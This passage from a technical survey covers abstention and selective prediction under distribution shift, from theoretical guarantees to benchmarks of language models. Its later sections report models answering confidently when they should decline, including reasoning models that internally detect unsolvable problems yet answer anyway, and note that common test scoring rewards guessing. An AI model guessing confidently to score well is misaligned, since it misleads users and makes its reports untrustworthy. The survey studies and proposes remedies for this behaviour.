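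A second version of the bound replaces TV with the share of test inputs in excess of $k$ times the training distribution, and multiplies the error term by $k$. The conservative classifier makes the same trade-off when it answers each input at most $k$ times as often as it occurs in training. Kalai and Kanade achieve this trade-off without knowing either distribution, but they have to assume that the true rule belongs to a known class.

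In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans and colleagues, 2024), the learner can reject a whole test distribution instead of individual inputs. It compares unlabelled test inputs with the training data, then either accepts the test distribution, with a guarantee of low error on it, or makes no predictions. It must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. This approach allows efficient algorithms for some classes, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs. But if a hospital has a few unusual patients, the learner might reject the whole distribution and make no predictions for any of them, including the typical patients.

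### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) extended Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's actions. The system has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, such as driving on dry roads. It also has recordings of the expert's situations in a new environment, but not the actions. The system must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

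If Rejectron runs separately at every step, small chances of error add up, and a task with $H$ steps needs a number of recordings proportional to $H^2$. Goel and colleagues instead pick a small set of "validators", other policies that match all of the expert's recorded actions. The system follows its main policy until any validator would act differently, and then stops.

The number of validators depends only on how often the system may stop too late. Suppose someone draws 20 validators and the expert's true policy from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the true policy departs from the main policy before all 20 validators do is at most 1/21. The true policy isn't a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some way of choosing the validators achieves the same bound for every policy that fits the recordings.

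For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed no longer grows with the length of the task if the total cost of a run stays bounded. Random policies need more recordings. The analysis excludes costs after the system stops, which is reasonable if a car can pull over safely, but not if it has to stop in the middle of a motorway.

### Wrong labels, wrong classes and hard searches

One wrong label can invalidate the strict guarantee. Suppose the training points in the threshold example are 0.02 apart, except for the gap between 0.40 and 0.60, and the true threshold is 0.5. If someone records the label at 0.40 as 1 by mistake, the only consistent thresholds lie between 0.38 and 0.40. The classifier then wrongly labels 0.45 as 1, and the user gets no warning. A mistake at 0.20 would be easier to notice because no threshold would fit the data.

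One remedy is to keep every hypothesis that disagrees with at most a fixed number of labels. If we allow one mistake, the remaining thresholds run from 0.36 to 0.60. This range includes the true threshold, and the thresholds in it disagree on 0.45, so the classifier abstains there. Khani and colleagues do the same for word mappings, but their fast check with two mappings then fails, because any small change to a mapping also stays within the allowance and the mappings never agree exactly.

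The methods that allow some errors can tolerate some label noise. Goldwasser and colleagues extend Rejectron to labels that are wrong at random with a probability below one half, given enough additional training examples. The guarantee gets much weaker if no classifier in the class is exactly right. When the best one has an error rate of $\eta$ both before and after the shift, no method can push both errors and abstentions below a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, so halving that level requires a class whose best classifier makes a quarter as many errors.

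El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), drop the assumption of noiseless labels in a different way. Under certain conditions, their classifier performs as well as the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. But the best hypothesis on the training distribution may be a bad one after a shift, for example when it is a straight line fitted to a curve.

A hypothesis class that is too small may not contain the true rule, and its hypotheses may all agree on a wrong label, as when they all classify cows by background. Adding hypotheses makes the class more likely to contain the true rule, but it can only reduce the number of inputs on which they all agree.

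Neural networks are an extreme case of this trade-off. El-Yaniv and Wiener test whether linear classifiers agree on a new input by adding it to the training data with each label in turn, and abstain if a classifier can fit the data both times. A large neural network can usually fit one extra example with either label, so it would abstain on almost every new input. Rejectron has a similar problem, because a flexible enough network can fit the training labels and still disagree with $h$ on nearly all the test inputs, even without a shift. The bounds don't help, because they require far more examples than the VC dimension, which is very large for such networks.

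The guarantees of Rejectron and of Kalai and Kanade's method also assume that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors. Kalai and Kanade note that finding it is computationally intractable even for some simple classes of classifiers. If training misses a classifier that fits the labels but disagrees with $h$ on many test inputs, Rejectron stops too early and may answer inputs on which it should have abstained. Limiting the network or its training can prevent needless abstention, but it makes such misses more likely.

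## Do these methods work for large language models?

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Most have billions of weights, so a full posterior is impractical to compute and even a small deep ensemble is very expensive to train. Covariate shift is also hard to define for them, because developers seldom publish the training data. A question about tax law may be new to the model or may have appeared in its training data many times, and the user can't tell which. Researchers therefore usually define shift relative to a smaller dataset, such as the one they used for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

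Free-text answers have no fixed set of labels. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either string understates the model's confidence in the answer. One solution is to make the model choose among numbered options, which turns it into an ordinary classifier. Another is to sample several answers and measure how well they agree.

A third approach checks the answer against evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split a scientific claim into conditions and use a second model to judge whether the available sentences support or contradict each one. With six language models, abstaining when confidence was low greatly reduced errors at moderate coverage. But the confidence score comes only from the essential condition with the most clear-cut evidence. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers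 blood pressure in children, and the evidence strongly supports the effect but doesn't mention children. Under their rule for answering questions, the system answers "yes" with high confidence.

### A posterior over a few added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves the original weight matrix $W_{\text{pre}}$ fixed and learns a correction:

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + s\,BA,$$

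where $s$ is a constant, $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 9, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 74,000, few enough to make a posterior affordable.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ as random. It generates each one from a much smaller random matrix $U$ (9 by 9 in the main experiments). Learned matrices expand $U$ to the right size, and the method then adds noise. Training fits the distribution of $U$ by variational inference, and each prediction averages several draws. Training takes 1.23 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and averaging four draws makes each prediction 2.8 times slower.

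To test the method under shift, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They then evaluated the model on two other sets of science questions (ARC) and on four subjects from the MMLU exams (computer science, engineering, law and health). Each cell below gives the result on OpenBookQA, the average over the two ARC sets and the average over the four MMLU subjects. Log loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, so lower is better.

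| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP model (ordinary LoRA) | 77.7 / 72.8 / 42.2 | 9.8 / 19.0 / 35.5 | 0.71 / 1.17 / 2.08 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 78.2 / 72.7 / 41.4 | 4.7 / 14.9 / 30.7 | 0.65 / 0.92 / 1.74 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7 / 72.4 / 43.3 | 7.2 / 7.9 / 18.2 | 0.67 / 0.78 / 1.41 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.1 / 73.9 / 42.7 | 3.5 / 4.3 / 17.2 | 0.62 / 0.74 / 1.39 |
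| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 / 74.2 / 43.1 | 5.7 / 6.7 / 15.2 | 0.49 / 0.81 / 1.28 |

Bayesian-LoRA had the best average calibration and log loss on the distant subjects. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated on OpenBookQA, both ARC sets and engineering, and had lower log loss on the easier ARC set (0.62 against 0.80). On engineering, Bayesian-LoRA was 37.5% accurate, against 41.2% for the MAP model. Differences of this size may be noise, because temperature scaling's reported accuracy on engineering is 3.2 points above the MAP model's, even though temperature scaling cannot change which answer has the highest probability.

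Assigning a probability of 25% to each of the four options in an MMLU question gives a log loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The Laplace approximation did no better than this, and the MAP model did much worse. Bayesian-LoRA did better overall but not in law, where its log loss was 1.42.

The test under shift did not include a deep ensemble, the strongest method in most of the earlier image and sleep experiments. The checkpoint ensemble averages versions of the model saved during one training run, which are likely to be more alike than models from separate runs. The posterior covers only the correction, so every draw shares the original weights, and averaging the draws cannot reveal an error that comes from those weights.

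### Learning a threshold from user feedback

Certified thresholds need held-out labelled examples from the same distribution as future inputs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops this requirement by adjusting the threshold while the model is in use. Its algorithm, ExAUL, keeps a probability for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. When a question arrives, the language model drafts an answer and computes a confidence score, usually from the agreement between five sampled answers. The algorithm draws a threshold at random. If the score is high enough, the algorithm shows the answer and the user marks it right or wrong.

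The user of the system chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the selective risk. The algorithm assigns these losses:

$$\text{right answer: } 0, \qquad \text{wrong answer: } \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{abstention: } \frac{1+\lambda\alpha}{1+\lambda}.$$

Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of questions. With 30,000 questions and a limit of 10%, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.994 and an abstention has a loss of 0.105, nearly the same losses as in Chow's rule with $c = \alpha$. After each question, thresholds with higher estimated losses become less probable.

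One user response provides information about many thresholds. Suppose the algorithm draws a threshold of 0.6, shows an answer with a score of 0.8, and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same error, so the algorithm can update them all. If the score is 0.5, the algorithm abstains, as it would have with any threshold above 0.5, and gets no feedback on whether the withheld answer was right. Because it observes some losses more often than others, it divides each loss by roughly the probability of observing it. Sharing feedback across thresholds removes a factor of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ from the theoretical bound on how much worse the algorithm does than the best fixed threshold.

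The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing all the earlier decisions. As $T$ grows, the bound on selective risk approaches $\alpha$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, as long as the algorithm keeps answering a reasonable share of the questions. The bound is loose for realistic numbers of questions. With 30,000 questions, 70% coverage, an $\alpha$ of 10% and 95% confidence, it guarantees only a selective risk below about 20%. Bringing the bound within one percentage point of $\alpha$ would take more than three million questions.

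The algorithm did much better than this in experiments. Lee and colleagues switched a stream of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to Natural Questions, a harder set that comes from search-engine queries. Without shared feedback, the selective risk rose sharply after the switch, while ExAUL kept it under control. They also varied the share of Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 questions, again with a limit of 10%. The table gives the selective risk over the whole stream when all the trivia came first:

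| Share from Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

When the two sets were mixed throughout the stream, an 80% share of Natural Questions raised the selective risk to 13.8% for GPT-5.4 and 13.0% for Llama.

These averages combine two datasets with very different error rates. In the streams with different shares, 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% of the answers to trivia questions. Someone who asked only the harder kind of question would therefore see about twice the permitted error rate, even if the stream as a whole met the limit.

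The guarantee also counts only the errors that users report. In these experiments, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, stood in for users, comparing each answer with the correct one. It agreed with human judges on about 92% of a sample of 4,300 answers, so they disagreed on about 8%, which is almost as large as the error limit. People who don't know the correct answer may give less reliable feedback than a model that has it.

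### Certified thresholds for multiple-choice decisions

Companies also use language models for routine choices, such as sending a customer's message to the right department. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention in this setting, where the model assigns a probability to each numbered option. Its system predicts the chance of an error from the top probability, its lead over the second option, the entropy, the number of options and a few other signals. For the smallest model, these include whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

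The system learns this prediction from ordinary examples and two practice shifts, using half of the calibration data. It uses the other half to certify a threshold with the same kind of bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv. But it tests the candidates from strictest to most permissive and keeps the last one before the first failure. Each kind of input with labelled examples gets its own threshold. Unfamiliar inputs get the stricter of the thresholds certified on the ordinary examples and on the practice shifts. After an alarm that the stream has changed, all inputs get that stricter threshold.

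If future inputs of a known kind come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the selective risk stays within the limit with at least 90% probability. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the limit failed. They used nine shifted test sets, including bank enquiries with 77 options, exam questions, and lists of options with altered wording or order. They fine-tuned each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The table gives average coverage, average selective risk and the number of tests that exceeded a 10% limit:

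| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 43% / 16.0% / 15 | 56% / 7.7% / 5 |
| Conformal sets, answer if one option remains | 54% / 24.5% / 14 | 74% / 12.1% / 9 |
| Learned score from uncertainty alone, certified threshold | 38% / 6.4% / 5 | 56% / 4.8% / 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33% / 5.2% / 4 | 60% / 6.2% / 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 33% / 5.8% / 3 | 53% / 3.8% / 2 |

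The learned scores exceeded the limit less often than the top probability did on the smaller model, although all of them ranked inputs almost equally well within each test set. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the top probability does not carry over between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77. Using a separate threshold for unfamiliar inputs, which was meant to be stricter, made little difference because it was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. The rule in the last row had the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after looking at the results and say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

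The averages combine very different test sets. In a separate experiment, the system abstained on all bank enquiries and financial news after a shift, but answered most of the general news. On exam questions, switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, both models still answered about 60% of the time.

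A lower limit of 5% was impractical. The system abstained on nearly every shifted input because it had too few calibration examples to certify so low an error rate. Its lack of violations at that limit is therefore not evidence that its scores were good.

Detectors based on confidence or on distance from familiar inputs caught at most 1% of changes in label proportions, because each individual input still looked normal. Comparing how often the model predicted each label with the usual frequency caught 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. The study covers models of up to 4 billion weights and mostly artificial shifts, so its figures may not apply to the largest models.

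### Confidence when evidence is missing

Users of commercial models often have to rely on the confidence that a model states in its answer. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether this confidence falls when the model has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. Its average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model fails to detect when it doesn't know the answer.

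The small drop in confidence is less of a problem than it seems, because the missing frames also had little effect on accuracy. The error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, while confidence fell by 2.8 points. A calibrated model's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does, not in proportion to the number of missing frames. With a threshold of 0.71, the model answered less often (coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%) but about as reliably (selective risk was 9.4% before and 9.3% after), which is what a user would want.

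A second experiment by Ortiz gives stronger evidence of overconfidence. It read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model's output. When the model was given only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average top probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to 9. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiment used 300 questions and one model, which is no longer recent.

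### How often do language models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should often decline to answer. Some questions have unknown answers, and others leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning a model to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

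*AbstentionBench* predates the current models, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. It used 6,069 pairs of images and instructions to test whether models that plan a robot's actions would decline unsuitable instructions. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference, and more reasoning effort reduced abstention.

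A model can fail to abstain even when it has the relevant information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For such models, a better posterior might help less than training them to use this internal signal when deciding whether to answer.

Many unanswerable questions concern familiar subjects, so they are not necessarily a good test of behaviour under shift. *PhantomBench* (2026) instead tests models on concepts that do not exist and so cannot have appeared in the training data as facts. It reports that a model's behaviour on these invented concepts reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real ones. Researchers can therefore study how models handle unfamiliar subjects without access to the training data.

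### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that language models give confident false answers partly because of how tests are usually scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, which is never less than the score for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess.

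Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the test's instructions, so that a model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer must then lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1-t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

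Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of them right, while the second declines to answer them:

| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Target of 20% | 62.5 | 60 |
| Target of 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Target of 75% | −20 | 60 |

Guessing still pays at a target of 20%, as it should, because the guesses are right 25% of the time.

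Earlier tests also penalised errors, but they usually did not state the size of the penalty, so a model had no basis for choosing when to answer. When a test states a confidence target, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds that target, whatever its value. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the scoring of established tests instead of adding separate tests for false answers, because a new test would not remove the reward for guessing on the old ones.

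The proposal works only if models can follow the stated target. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to seek advice instead of answering if their confidence was below a given level. At a level of 100%, a model should almost always abstain, but only 13 of 20 wordings of the instruction made GPT-4o abstain more than 80% of the time. A model could therefore score poorly because it misinterprets the instructions, because its confidence is inaccurate, or both.

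Large penalties also magnify grading mistakes. At a target of 90%, marking a correct answer as wrong changes the score from 1 to −9. This matters for tests with free-text answers, where the grader is often another language model. Someone must also choose the target, and the choice can change which model ranks first, as the table above shows. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and declined answers would let readers apply their own penalty.

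The scoring rule gives developers a reason to improve a model's confidence estimates, but only on the questions in the test. A model could learn when to abstain on familiar exam subjects and still answer too readily on others, so a test of abstention under shift also needs questions unlike those developers used for tuning.
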